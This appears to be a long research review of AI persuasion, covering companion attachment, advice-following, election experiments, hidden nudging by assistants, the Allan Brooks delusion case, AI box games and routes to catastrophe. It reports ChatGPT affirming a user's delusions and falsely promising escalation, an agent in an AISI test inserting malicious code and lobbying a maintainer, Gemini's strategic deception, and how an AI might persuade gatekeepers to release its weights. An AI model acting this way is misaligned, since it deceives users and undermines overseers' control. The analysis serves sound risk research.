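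Participants' attachment grew, however. Each week, they reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Their sadness averaged 6 points higher with the companion-like versions and rose faster over the month, even as they felt less and less understood. Those who had used a companion-like version were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Psychologists who study dependence distinguish wanting something from liking it, and people who gamble or use drugs can come to want what they no longer enjoy.

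The resemblance to addiction is fairly weak here. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily access, and people are often sorry to see something end. Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. That is fewer than the 28% expected if the two changes were unrelated, since wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%.

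The randomised comparison is better evidence. About one more person developed this pattern for every 23 who used a companion-like version instead of a tool-like one. When they also talked about personal matters instead of politics, it was about one more for every 11. Attachment was highest with a moderately warm version, set at half the maximum warmth, rather than with the warmest. The researchers estimate that the typical leading model of 2025 was already a little over halfway to that level.

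When the study ended, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were twice as high as in a parallel study whose participants had talked to the AI only once, though the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two studies. A month with a companion-like version didn't measurably improve emotional or social health compared with a month with a tool-like one. People who discussed personal matters ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

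Participants had signed up for daily sessions, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have found it hard to quit. It does suggest that enjoyment is a bad guide to when to leave, since attachment can keep growing after enjoyment starts to fade.

### Free delegation or eroded agency

Another AISI experiment, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), measured how often people act on a chatbot's advice. 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed personal matters said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Within the first group, giving the model personal information raised the rate only from 73.6% to 77.7%.

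People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, and Luettgau and colleagues worry that people failed to adjust their trust to the possible consequences. That may be too harsh, because the advice was nearly always sound, and people had little reason to follow sound advice less just because more depended on it. Only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter removed those before anyone saw them. People with the most severe problems did follow the advice least often, at 62%. These rates of following advice are self-reported.

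The advice had no more lasting benefit for well-being than chatting about hobbies, and right after the conversation, people who had discussed personal matters felt slightly worse than the control group. This is weak evidence against the idea that people delegate because it makes their lives better. But well-being is a crude measure, and someone who finally sees a dentist on a chatbot's advice may have done the right thing without being happier three weeks later.

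These findings can be read in two ways. One is that people hand a chatbot decisions they would rather not make, as they might with an accountant, and rate it highly because they value the service. Sharma and colleagues allow that the ratings might reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and they don't regard deference or even a loss of skill as bad in itself. Few people, for example, are worse off because they can't navigate by the stars. The other reading is that with each decision people hand over, they become less practised at deciding and more convinced that they need help, until they consent mostly out of habit.

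Many outcomes fit either reading. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which people spent four days reflecting on their careers, either with a GPT-4o chatbot or in a written journal. Those who used the chatbot ended up less committed to their career plans. The chatbot may have made people doubt good plans, or helped them notice weak ones that they would have missed by journaling. A measure of commitment can't distinguish the two.

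A better test is whether people's trust depends on the quality of the advice, because someone who delegates freely should notice a bad adviser and stop listening. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people adopted an AI's moral advice less often when it justified the advice badly, which favours the view that they delegate freely. In the fund experiment, however, about two-thirds of investors bought the worse fund when the chatbot promoted it. People seem to judge the reasons they are given, but this protects them much better from badly justified advice than from bad advice with plausible reasons.

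Researchers could also take chatbots away from a random half of regular users for a few months. The fear of eroded agency would look exaggerated if those people then decided as well as they had before they ever used one, but not if they struggled with choices they used to make easily. Researchers could also follow the same users across many conversations, which Sharma and colleagues could not do, to see whether people who ask for one script go on to ask for many. And they could explain to people, months after a decision, how the AI had influenced them and ask whether they would decide the same way again.

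For now, free delegation seems the better description of most conversations, because Sharma and colleagues rarely found severe potential for harm. It is least convincing for people in crisis, whose consent counts least and who are least able to argue with the AI, check its claims or leave the conversation. About 1 in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, and both the potential for harm and the signs of actual harm increased with vulnerability.

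### Habits that might help

Tomaino's experiments offer the most direct evidence that a change in the user's attitude can reduce an AI's influence. People who start a conversation intending to change the chatbot's mind argue more and give way less. But they also resist good advice, so this approach is better suited to a chatbot that is selling something than to one that is explaining a diagnosis.

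Keeping personal details private probably achieves less than people expect. Information about the user added little to the model's influence in both Luettgau and colleagues' experiment and the *Science* study of political persuasion. Keeping details private is also hard. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, people reported feeling comfortable sharing personal information even with the coldest models. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* describes AISI research in which 16,000 people played deception games that rewarded them for keeping secrets from an AI. The AI systems were better than humans at getting the secrets out of them.

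Experience with chatbots has mixed effects. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, frequent users seemed to account for flattery better than others, but in Luettgau and colleagues' experiment, experienced users were more likely to follow the chatbot's advice. People may learn from experience how a chatbot flatters without becoming warier of its recommendations.

MIT Sloan recommends that companies check an AI's answers outside the chat, have other AI systems judge them, and train staff to recognise its persuasion tactics. What happened to the consultants supports checking outside the chat, but the training is less certain to help, because warnings had no effect on people using slanted writing assistants. Asking the AI for a table can remove some of the slanted wording. In a personal dispute, it may help to ask how the other person would tell the story, because sycophantic replies often leave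 that person out.

The woman with $1,000 could open a second chatbot from a company that sells neither fund, give it the fees and past returns of both, and ask for the strongest case against each without revealing which one she prefers. If its answer differs from the bank's, she has learned something she could not have learned by arguing with the first chatbot. Agreement between the two should reassure her only somewhat, because similar training may have taught both to make the same mistake.

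## What has AI persuasion done outside experiments?

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for effects of AI persuasion in American politics and on social media and found hardly any. Yet AI should be valuable to anyone who needs votes if it can beat elite debaters and professional canvassers.

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts in the November 2026 midterms, but acknowledged that the adverts weren't very effective. Republicans did about 90% of this spending and lost heavily. Tadepalli argues that if the adverts had won over many voters late in the race, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. A few campaigns also used chatbots to text with voters. One reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied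 stayed engaged for an hour or more.

Covert propaganda has done no better. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. The first covered five operations, none of which scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far a campaign spreads. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China, but Tadepalli doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind.

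This evidence makes a huge effect unlikely, but it can't rule out a modest one. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the adverts, and polls that miss by four points can't detect a one-point shift. The polls would also have already counted anyone persuaded early, so comparing them with the results tests only for last-minute persuasion. Campaigns used AI to make adverts, but few tried conversations, which produced the largest effects in experiments. The influence operations OpenAI catches may be clumsier than the ones it misses, and a careful propagandist can run an open model that OpenAI can't monitor.

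There is at least one counterexample. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes how researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The accounts apparently ranked at the 98th percentile of real users for changing people's minds. They also lied, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. But people go to that forum to hear opposing arguments, so the AI didn't have to win their attention.

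Linch and Simon explain the puzzle differently. Linch gives more weight to the weak effects in the world than to the experiments, and guesses that AI's overall persuasive ability is between an ordinary person's and an average professional's. (Linch defines persuasion very broadly, to include building relationships and inventing ideologies.) Simon thinks AI does have the skill, but that skill is the "easy" part and getting someone's attention is much harder. If attention is all that AI lacks, its influence could grow as people talk to it more, but if it lacks skill, more time spent with chatbots won't change much until the models improve.

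### Three national elections

*Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) reports the closest test to a real campaign. Chatbots argued for one of the leading candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections.

Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the American experiment involved more than 2,300 people two months before the vote. On a 100-point scale, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the effect of adverts tested in the previous two elections. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. According to The Spokesman-Review, roughly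 one voter in ten in Canada and Poland switched to supporting the chatbot's candidate, compared with one in 25 in the United States.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that these conversations lasted only three rounds and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. It also describes a related experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where the shifts again reached double digits. One plausible explanation is that Americans had been hearing about Trump for nearly a decade, so a chatbot could tell them little that was new, while most people know far less about the regulation of psychedelics.

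As in the *Science* study, the chatbots persuaded people largely by using facts, and they became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from doing so. Their claims were mostly accurate, but in all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, despite instructions to be truthful.

The elections were real, but the study was still an experiment. According to Nature Asia, participants had agreed to take part and knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Each heard from one chatbot arguing for one side, and reported how they meant to vote, not how they voted. David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, told Waldron that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them, and that getting people to engage is hard.

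### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to estimate what it would cost to clear that bar. They first ran two experiments with 10,417 people and found that talking to a chatbot was about as persuasive as watching a video by a human advocate or a campaign advert. On whether illegal immigrants should get the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, the video and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later.

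The cost of persuading one voter is the cost of reaching one person divided by the chance of changing that person's mind. Political practitioners told the researchers that a YouTube advert viewers can't skip costs about $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents a view. People at home pay less attention than participants in a study, so the researchers assumed the advert would have only 1% of its experimental effect of 5 percentage points. That is 0.05 points, or one changed mind for every 2,000 views, which would cost $100.

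For chatbots, they assumed that the full 5-point effect would carry over, so one conversation in 20 would change someone's mind. They then tried three ways of finding people to talk to the chatbots.

| Method of recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| Adverts on Meta's platforms, offering $1 to talk | $2.64 | $53 |
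| Paying participants on Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

Simon gives the range in the published version as $48 to $75. That makes chatbots look cheaper than adverts, but the comparison depends heavily on how much of the advert's effect would survive outside the experiment. The researchers had asked 12 experts to estimate this, and the lowest answer was 1%. The median was 14%, which would bring the cost of persuading a voter with adverts down to about $7. Adverts would match even the cheapest chatbot conversations if they kept just over 2% of their effect.

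The estimated cost of persuading a voter with a chatbot is probably too low as well. Chen and colleagues found that people who came through Meta were less willing to engage than the participants in their experiments. If the conversations were half as effective as assumed, each persuaded voter would cost twice as much. But a more persuasive model would lower the cost. Chen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a conversation, while the AI that beat the debaters wrote several times as much.

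### Why skill isn't enough

Few people will give ten unpaid minutes to a stranger's chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert offering a dollar, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages, which is fewer than one in 100. Showing the advert to 130 million American adults would produce an estimated 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. At the trial's prices, that would cost roughly $4 million, a small sum for a national campaign, so the campaign would be limited by how many people were willing to talk to the chatbot, rather than by money.

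The number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. Under the researchers' assumptions, a conversation is 100 times as likely as a YouTube advert to change someone's mind. But a month of adverts could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes, while talking to all of Prolific's 110,000 American users would win about 5,500.

The election experiments measured what happens when voters hear from only one side's chatbot. In a real campaign, both parties can buy the same models, and if two equally good chatbots talk to the same voters, most of their effects should cancel out. A campaign would then gain only from voters its opponents hadn't reached, or from being the first to adopt the technology.

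Finally, most of the change wears off within months. A campaign can avoid this by talking to people just before they vote, but its opponents will be trying to reach the same people in the same weeks, and advertising becomes more expensive as an election approaches.

### An assistant people already use

A company that runs a popular assistant doesn't need to buy adverts or pay people a dollar to talk to the assistant, because users start conversations themselves. The company could in principle slip its political views into those conversations. Velez and colleagues designed their eight-week experiment to test how well this would work.

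Researchers built an assistant with web search, a voice mode and other features of commercial assistants, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. The 3,160 participants used it for four weeks before the experiment began, and many brought over their preferences from the AI they normally used. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fit naturally. The other participants used the same assistant without that instruction.

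The researchers expected nearly everyone in the first group to encounter the arguments, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to everyone's daily news page and suggested economic topics on the home screen. Even so, 40% hadn't seen a single mention by the end. The assistant raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations.

Opinions in the group moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation. The hidden arguments would have shifted a yes-or-no vote by about 1 percentage point, which is too small for the experiment to distinguish from zero.

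The subject seldom came up, which explains only part of the result. Adjusting for the people who never heard the assigned arguments doubles the effect, to 0.068. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last day before the final survey, the same adjustment gives 0.14, which suggests that some of the influence had faded for everyone else. This comparison is less secure because people's own behaviour determined who had a recent opening. Even 0.14 is well under half the effect of the open conversation. The most likely reason for the remaining gap is that a passing remark is a weak form of persuasion. In conversations that mentioned basic income, the sentences about it totalled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

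This result favours Simon's explanation over Linch's, at least for conversations about policy. The AI persuaded one group well when they were paying attention to the subject, but hardly moved a comparable group that wasn't. Attention to the assistant wasn't enough, since people used it in more than 92,000 sessions but paid almost no attention to basic income in them.

Daily use of a trusted assistant weakens some obstacles to persuasion more than others. Whoever controls the assistant can reach its users at almost no cost. Users may also resist less, since Tomaino found that people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI. Participants who trusted the assistant shifted somewhat more than those who didn't, though the difference could be due to chance. Rivals lose some influence because they take no part in the private conversation, even if the user hears from them elsewhere.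 Repetition could in theory make up for the fading of persuasive effects, but weekly surveys showed no sign of the effects building up.

The company also has to avoid being noticed. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments, which was obvious to users. The assistant in the experiment was far more subtle. Its users still rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. They didn't use it any less during the study, so the company might lose little business. Outsiders could also catch a company by regularly asking its chatbot the same questions and comparing the answers.

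Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a determined company could have a larger effect by training the model to persuade, making it argue more forcefully, or having it draw on slanted sources. On the other hand, they chose an issue on which opinions should move easily, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. An effect of 1 point, if real, could still decide a close election and would cost the company very little.

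The experiment is much less reassuring about shopping and money than about politics. Elections and voting came up in only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, and requests for advice on how to vote in about 0.01%. By contrast, someone who asks which fund to buy has already raised the subject and wants a long answer. A bank's chatbot can bring up the subject without being asked, and it has the customer's full attention for the only decision the bank cares about. Tadepalli's evidence doesn't cover this kind of influence, which would also be hard to detect from outside because nobody knows what the customers would otherwise have bought.

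### A million words

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. The *New York Times* reporter Kashmir Hill wrote about the case. Adler (2025) later analysed the full transcripts, which run to more than a million words, with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*.

Over nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that signals from his future self showed he couldn't die. According to Adler, OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag the messages ChatGPT sent him, so the company could have recognised what was happening.

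Brooks eventually realised that the chatbot had been encouraging him, and he tried to report it so that OpenAI could protect other users. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally". When he asked sceptically whether that was true, it assured him that it was, and that his distress had automatically triggered a critical alert. Adler describes these as false promises. Brooks had stopped believing the grand story by then, but he still relied on ChatGPT to tell him what it could do.

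The transcripts are unusually good evidence of what the chatbot contributed, since they record each claim it made and each time it encouraged Brooks. But we can't tell from them what would have happened to him without it. He might have lost interest in the idea within a day, or found encouragement somewhere else. The first seems more likely because the belief developed during the conversation, but we can't be sure from one case.

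Counting reported cases, deaths or lawsuits wouldn't show how much harm chatbots have caused either. Some people develop delusions without a chatbot's influence, and because chatbots are so widely used, some of those people will be talking to one at the time. A count could therefore include cases that chatbots didn't cause. Lawsuits contain allegations that a court has yet to test. Counts could also miss people who are ashamed of what they came to believe and may never tell anyone. A better estimate would come from following similar people who use chatbots heavily or lightly and comparing how many in each group become delusional.

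*Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) offers some evidence about why chatbots keep affirming users' delusions. In small tests, language models talked to simulated users with delusions. The models correctly criticised a delusional claim when they saw it on its own, but affirmed it in the middle of a conversation. When told to be honest, they pushed back for a few turns and then drifted into agreement again. Luthra suspects that a model's earlier affirmations outweigh a brief correction, but hasn't tested this. If Luthra is right, a chatbot becomes less able to help the longer a delusional conversation lasts.

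### Needing only a few people

Simon lists scams and talking people into joining a cult among the possible misuses of persuasive AI. Both can succeed by persuading far fewer people than an election campaign needs. Suppose a scammer's chatbot texts 100,000 people and 1.7% respond, the same rate as for the political campaign. If one in 100 of those 1,700 conversations ends with someone handing over $1,000, the scammer collects $17,000. A political campaign would consider 17 votes a failure, but a recruiter for a violent group might need only one or two people.

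Scammers also benefit from a selection effect that hurts campaigns. The people who reply to an unexpected message and keep talking are a small and unusual group, but they probably include many of those most likely to pay. If AI lowers the cost of long conversations enough for a scammer to hold one with everyone who answers, it can help the scammer even if it is no more persuasive than a human fraudster.

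When a scam victim sends money, the deception has worked, but human scammers also take people's money with the same stories, so the loss alone doesn't show what AI added. Similarly, if someone joins a group after talking to both a chatbot and the group's members, the decision to join doesn't show what the chatbot contributed. OpenAI's reports on influence operations show that propagandists used its model, but not that the propaganda changed anyone's opinion.

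### Why averages miss severe harm

Suppose chatbots lead one user in 100,000 into a severe delusion, moving that person's belief by the full length of a 100-point scale. The average belief among all users would move by a thousandth of a point, which no poll could detect. An experiment the size of Velez and colleagues' would have about a 3% chance of including such a person. But 500 million users would include 5,000 of them. The rate is invented, but the same reasoning applies to any rare harm. Weak effects on the public can therefore coexist with severe harm to a few individuals, and we can infer little about one from evidence of the other.

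The obstacles that limit a campaign also barely apply in a case like Brooks's. Nobody had to buy his attention because he kept coming back, and he and the chatbot together wrote an average of more than 30,000 words a day. No rival in the chat argued the other side, and each new session could renew the belief before it faded. The chatbot also didn't need to reach many people, since the harm to one person was serious.

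## Could persuasion alone lead to a catastrophe?

Deluding one user in 100,000 would not sway an election, but it could do great harm if that user controlled something dangerous. People who worried about advanced AI were discussing such a case by the early 2000s. Some proposed keeping the AI in a "box", a sealed computer that could exchange only text with a human gatekeeper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, replied that a machine much more intelligent than people would talk the gatekeeper into releasing it. When others told him that nothing it said could persuade them, he offered to play the AI himself.

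Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. Each game was a private typed conversation of at least two hours. Yudkowsky offered Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 to keep the AI in its box, but both men let it out. The players had agreed to keep the conversations secret, so outsiders don't know what Yudkowsky said.

In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reports three more games in which people offered him thousands of dollars if he could get out. He won the first and lost the other two. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, another player reports winning twice as the AI.

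These games count against the claim that text alone can never change the mind of someone who has firmly decided to refuse, because a single genuine counterexample is enough to refute it. They are weak evidence for anything more. There were very few games, the players volunteered, and the secrecy prevents anyone from checking whether the same arguments would work on other people. The gatekeepers also knew that no real AI would escape. A gatekeeper who already thought AI was dangerous might even have been glad to lose, because a surprising result would draw attention to the problem. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He did worse when release would cost the gatekeeper real money, as one might expect, but three games are too few to establish that the money made the difference.

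The rules Yudkowsky wrote after the second game also removed most of what protects a gatekeeper. The gatekeeper couldn't talk to friends. If he wanted a week to think, the AI player could announce that a week had passed, and if he tested one of the AI's inventions, the AI player decided the result. The rules suited Yudkowsky's question of whether one person can hold out alone, but a sensible organisation wouldn't isolate its gatekeeper.

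### Three routes to large-scale harm

A catastrophe would mean something like thousands of deaths, or an irreversible loss of control over a government or AI. Words can do damage on that scale only if people or machines act on them. A person or state could use persuasive AI to gain power. An AI with aims of its own could persuade people to act for it. Or many people could defer to similar systems that nobody is directing and make the same mistakes.

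| Route | Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A person or state gains power | Get a model that persuades on command | Shown in experiments |
| | Reach enough people, or the right ones | Little success with the public |
| | Change what they do when much is at stake | Not tested |
| | Gain power that opponents can't take back | None |
| An AI gets people to act for it | Have an aim that conflicts with people's | Hints in tests |
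| | Try to persuade people without being told to | Seen in a 2026 test |
| | Get someone with the right access to do serious harm | Failed in that test |
| | Avoid discovery until it is too late | None |
| Many people defer to similar systems | Act on the systems' advice | Shown for everyday advice |
| | Receive the same serious mistake | Plausible, hardly measured |
| | Fail to notice and correct it | None |

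Each route needs all of its steps, so strong evidence for the early ones doesn't make up for a lack of evidence later on.

### Power for a person or a state

Anyone who wants a persuasive model can get one. Three leading companies' models argued for conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues told them to, and Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. The lack of visible effects in elections suggests that reaching the public has been much harder. A campaign has to compete for attention, and its opponents can answer it.

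A government that controls the news and can ban rival chatbots could put one assistant on every phone and have it talk to people daily for years. No experiment has come close to testing that. But such a government already holds most of the power in its country, so persuasive AI would probably help it keep power more than gain it. The assistant's effect would also be hard to separate from the effects of censorship and fear, since people in a dictatorship have good reasons to profess beliefs they don't hold.

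A plot that needs only a few people doesn't have to win the public's attention. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists some recent reports that state-linked actors have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies, and that extremist groups have used it to recruit on a larger scale. These cases show that people with bad intentions consider AI's influence worth using, but as AISI points out, the cases don't show how effective that influence was.

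### An AI that gets people to act for it

Gausen, an AISI researcher who studies how AI influences people, calls that influence a weak link in other dangers, such as the loss of control over AI or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it up). Suppose an AI wanted a copy of itself running where its developer couldn't switch it off, and the developer's security system released the weights only with an engineer's approval. Persuading the engineer wouldn't be enough, because the AI would also need somewhere to run the copy and a way to avoid discovery.

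AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. In July 2026, one agent tried to complete the task by adding malicious code to a real, publicly used software project, and tried to persuade its maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused.

AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

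AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, neither of which reflects how the public uses these models. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. This error doesn't fully explain what happened, because agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions. AISI can't yet say to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

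The incident is good evidence that a model will sometimes try, without anyone suggesting it, to persuade a stranger to do something harmful. But the model was working on a task that AISI had set, so the incident is poor evidence that it had aims of its own. The maintainer would have done the same damage by agreeing, whatever the model's aims. Those aims matter more for what happens afterwards, because an agent that is only solving a puzzle has no reason to continue once it has the answer, while an agent that wants to stay beyond human control has a reason to keep going.

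The refusal is only partly reassuring. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance, not on a technical barrier. The agents' unsanctioned activity also went unnoticed from 25 to 28 July, although AISI's security team stopped all of it within about an hour of noticing.

There are hints that models may deceive people in other settings. Outside testers for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind judged this very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was too poor at acting unnoticed and at understanding its own situation. That reassurance may not last, because three months later Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness that no other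 model had passed consistently. However, its results on other tests were uneven, and it did no better at stealth.

An AI that could break into a system directly wouldn't need to persuade anyone. Persuasion matters for this route mainly where people still have to approve something, so its importance depends on how many of those approvals remain as companies hand more work to AI agents.

### Many people with the same adviser

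The third kind of catastrophe could happen without anyone intending it. People already act on chatbots' advice, and in Luettgau and colleagues' experiment about three-quarters said they had followed it. Most mistakes stay small when people ask different advisers, because the advisers make different ones, but a mistake by an adviser they all share can affect everyone who follows its advice.

Imagine ten banks deciding whether a new kind of loan is safe. If each has its own analysts, who have a 10% chance of wrongly calling it safe, and the teams judge independently, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.1 multiplied by itself ten times, or 1 in 10 billion. If all ten rely on a model with the same 10% error rate, the chance is 1 in 10. The model is no worse than the analysts, and each bank is as safe on its own as before, but a crisis that was almost impossible has become fairly likely. (Real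 analysts read the same newspapers and copy one another, so 1 in 10 billion is far too optimistic, but the comparison still holds.)

Few studies have looked for AI errors that cause people to make the same serious decision. A flaw that several models learned from similar training data could produce a shared error. The flattery that Chandra and colleagues modelled doesn't, because it pushes different users towards different beliefs. AISI found that AI models did not appear to be driving belief in misinformation during one election in one country. But it studied short sessions with a handful of models, and its result is weak evidence about mistakes that the experts checking for misinformation would also make.

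This route is also persuasion only in a loose sense. The model's answer isn't an attempt to convince the banks of anything, and the model might give the same answer to someone who disagreed. The danger comes from how many people accept the answer without checking it, so having some of the banks use something else would help more than making the model less persuasive.

### One person in a hundred

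A person or an AI that needs human help is much more likely to get it if anyone can provide it than if only one particular person can. Suppose an AI asks people for a harmful favour, and each person has a 1% chance of agreeing, regardless of what the others do. If it asks 300 people, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance that at least one agrees is about 95%. With 69 people, that chance is already just over 50%.

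If the AI needs one particular person, such as the only engineer who can approve a release, the chance stays at 1% however many other people it could ask. A model that could persuade anyone at will would be far more dangerous than today's models in this case, but hardly more dangerous in the case of the 300. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* similarly suggests that the main risk of AI-generated content may lie in its scale, speed and coordination rather than in how persuasive each message is.

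Many organisations require two people to approve a dangerous act, such as launching nuclear weapons or making a very large payment. If an AI has an independent 1% chance of persuading each of two particular people, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of persuading both. Even if it can try 300 separate pairs, its chance of success is only about 3%, compared with 95% if it could try 300 people and needed to persuade only one.

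That protection depends on who chooses the pairs. If any two of the 300 people can act together, the AI needs only two accomplices, and its chance of success goes back up to about 80%. A rule that requires two signatures is much weaker if the person asking can choose who signs. Yudkowsky suggested running his game with a committee of gatekeepers, all or most of whom the AI would have to convince, but said he didn't have time to try it.

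These figures also assume that people decide independently, which often isn't true. Three kinds of dependence change the result a great deal:

- **Colleagues influence each other.** Once the AI has persuaded one of a pair, that person may argue its case to the other. If the second person then agrees 30% of the time instead of 1%, the chance of winning over a given pair rises from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. With 300 pairs, the overall chance rises from 3% to 59%. The same problem arises if both people ask the same AI model for a second opinion.
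- **People raise the alarm.** Suppose the AI approaches people one at a time, 5% of them report it, and a single report ends the attempt. A report is then five times as likely as an agreement at every step, so the AI finds an accomplice first only about one time in six. Writing to everyone at once gets round this if the accomplice can act before anybody responds to the reports.
- **People are alike.** An argument that fails on one trained guard may fail on all of them for the same reason. In the extreme case, where everyone gives the same answer, asking 300 people is no better than asking one.

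The 1% figure is invented, and nobody has measured how often people can be persuaded to commit a catastrophic act. If the rate were one in a million, asking 300 people would give only a 0.03% chance that at least one would agree, and the AI would have to ask nearly 700,000 people for an even chance. A scammer can approach that many people because almost everyone has some money. But few people can release a dangerous pathogen or a model's weights, and their employers usually screen and train them. This suggests that AI persuasion is more dangerous for fraud and recruitment than for acts that could kill thousands at once.

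### How developers and regulators rate the risk

Google added harmful manipulation to its list of severe risks in September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the threshold for this risk at a model that can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and may change it substantially.

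The framework recommends the same level of protection against theft for models that reach this threshold as for models that help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It advises against stricter security because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself. That reasoning is reasonable for propaganda, which gives opponents time to respond, but less convincing for a case like the AI box, in which one persuaded person could do the damage in an afternoon.

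The threshold also covers only one of the three routes. Google DeepMind classes manipulation as misuse, which means that a person directs the model. The framework's misalignment rules would cover an AI that persuaded people for its own ends. The framework has no threshold for millions of people making the same mistake.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 3 Pro with information cards in a study of 610 people, using much the same method as Akbulut and colleagues. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the cards on most measures. It used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did not do significantly better.

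Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) gives a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changes in belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. If 20% of the people who read the cards had changed their views, a ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47% of those who talked to the model did. Google DeepMind concluded that the model hadn't reached the level that triggers a closer investigation, but it doesn't state in the report what odds ratio would reach that level. These results date from February 2026, and Google has since published a safety report on a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon.

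An outside reader therefore can't tell how close the model came. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, criticises the framework more broadly for relying on the company's internal judgement and not committing it to involve outside experts at any particular point. The test also doesn't match the threshold, which concerns severe harm in high-stakes contexts, while the participants signed petitions and gave away small sums.

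OpenAI made the opposite decision. Its Preparedness Framework, which has much the same purpose as Google's document, originally included persuasion among its tracked risks, but OpenAI removed it in April 2025. The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said the risks of persuasion don't meet the framework's criteria, one of which is that the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. It said it would instead deal with persuasion through rules on how its models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations.

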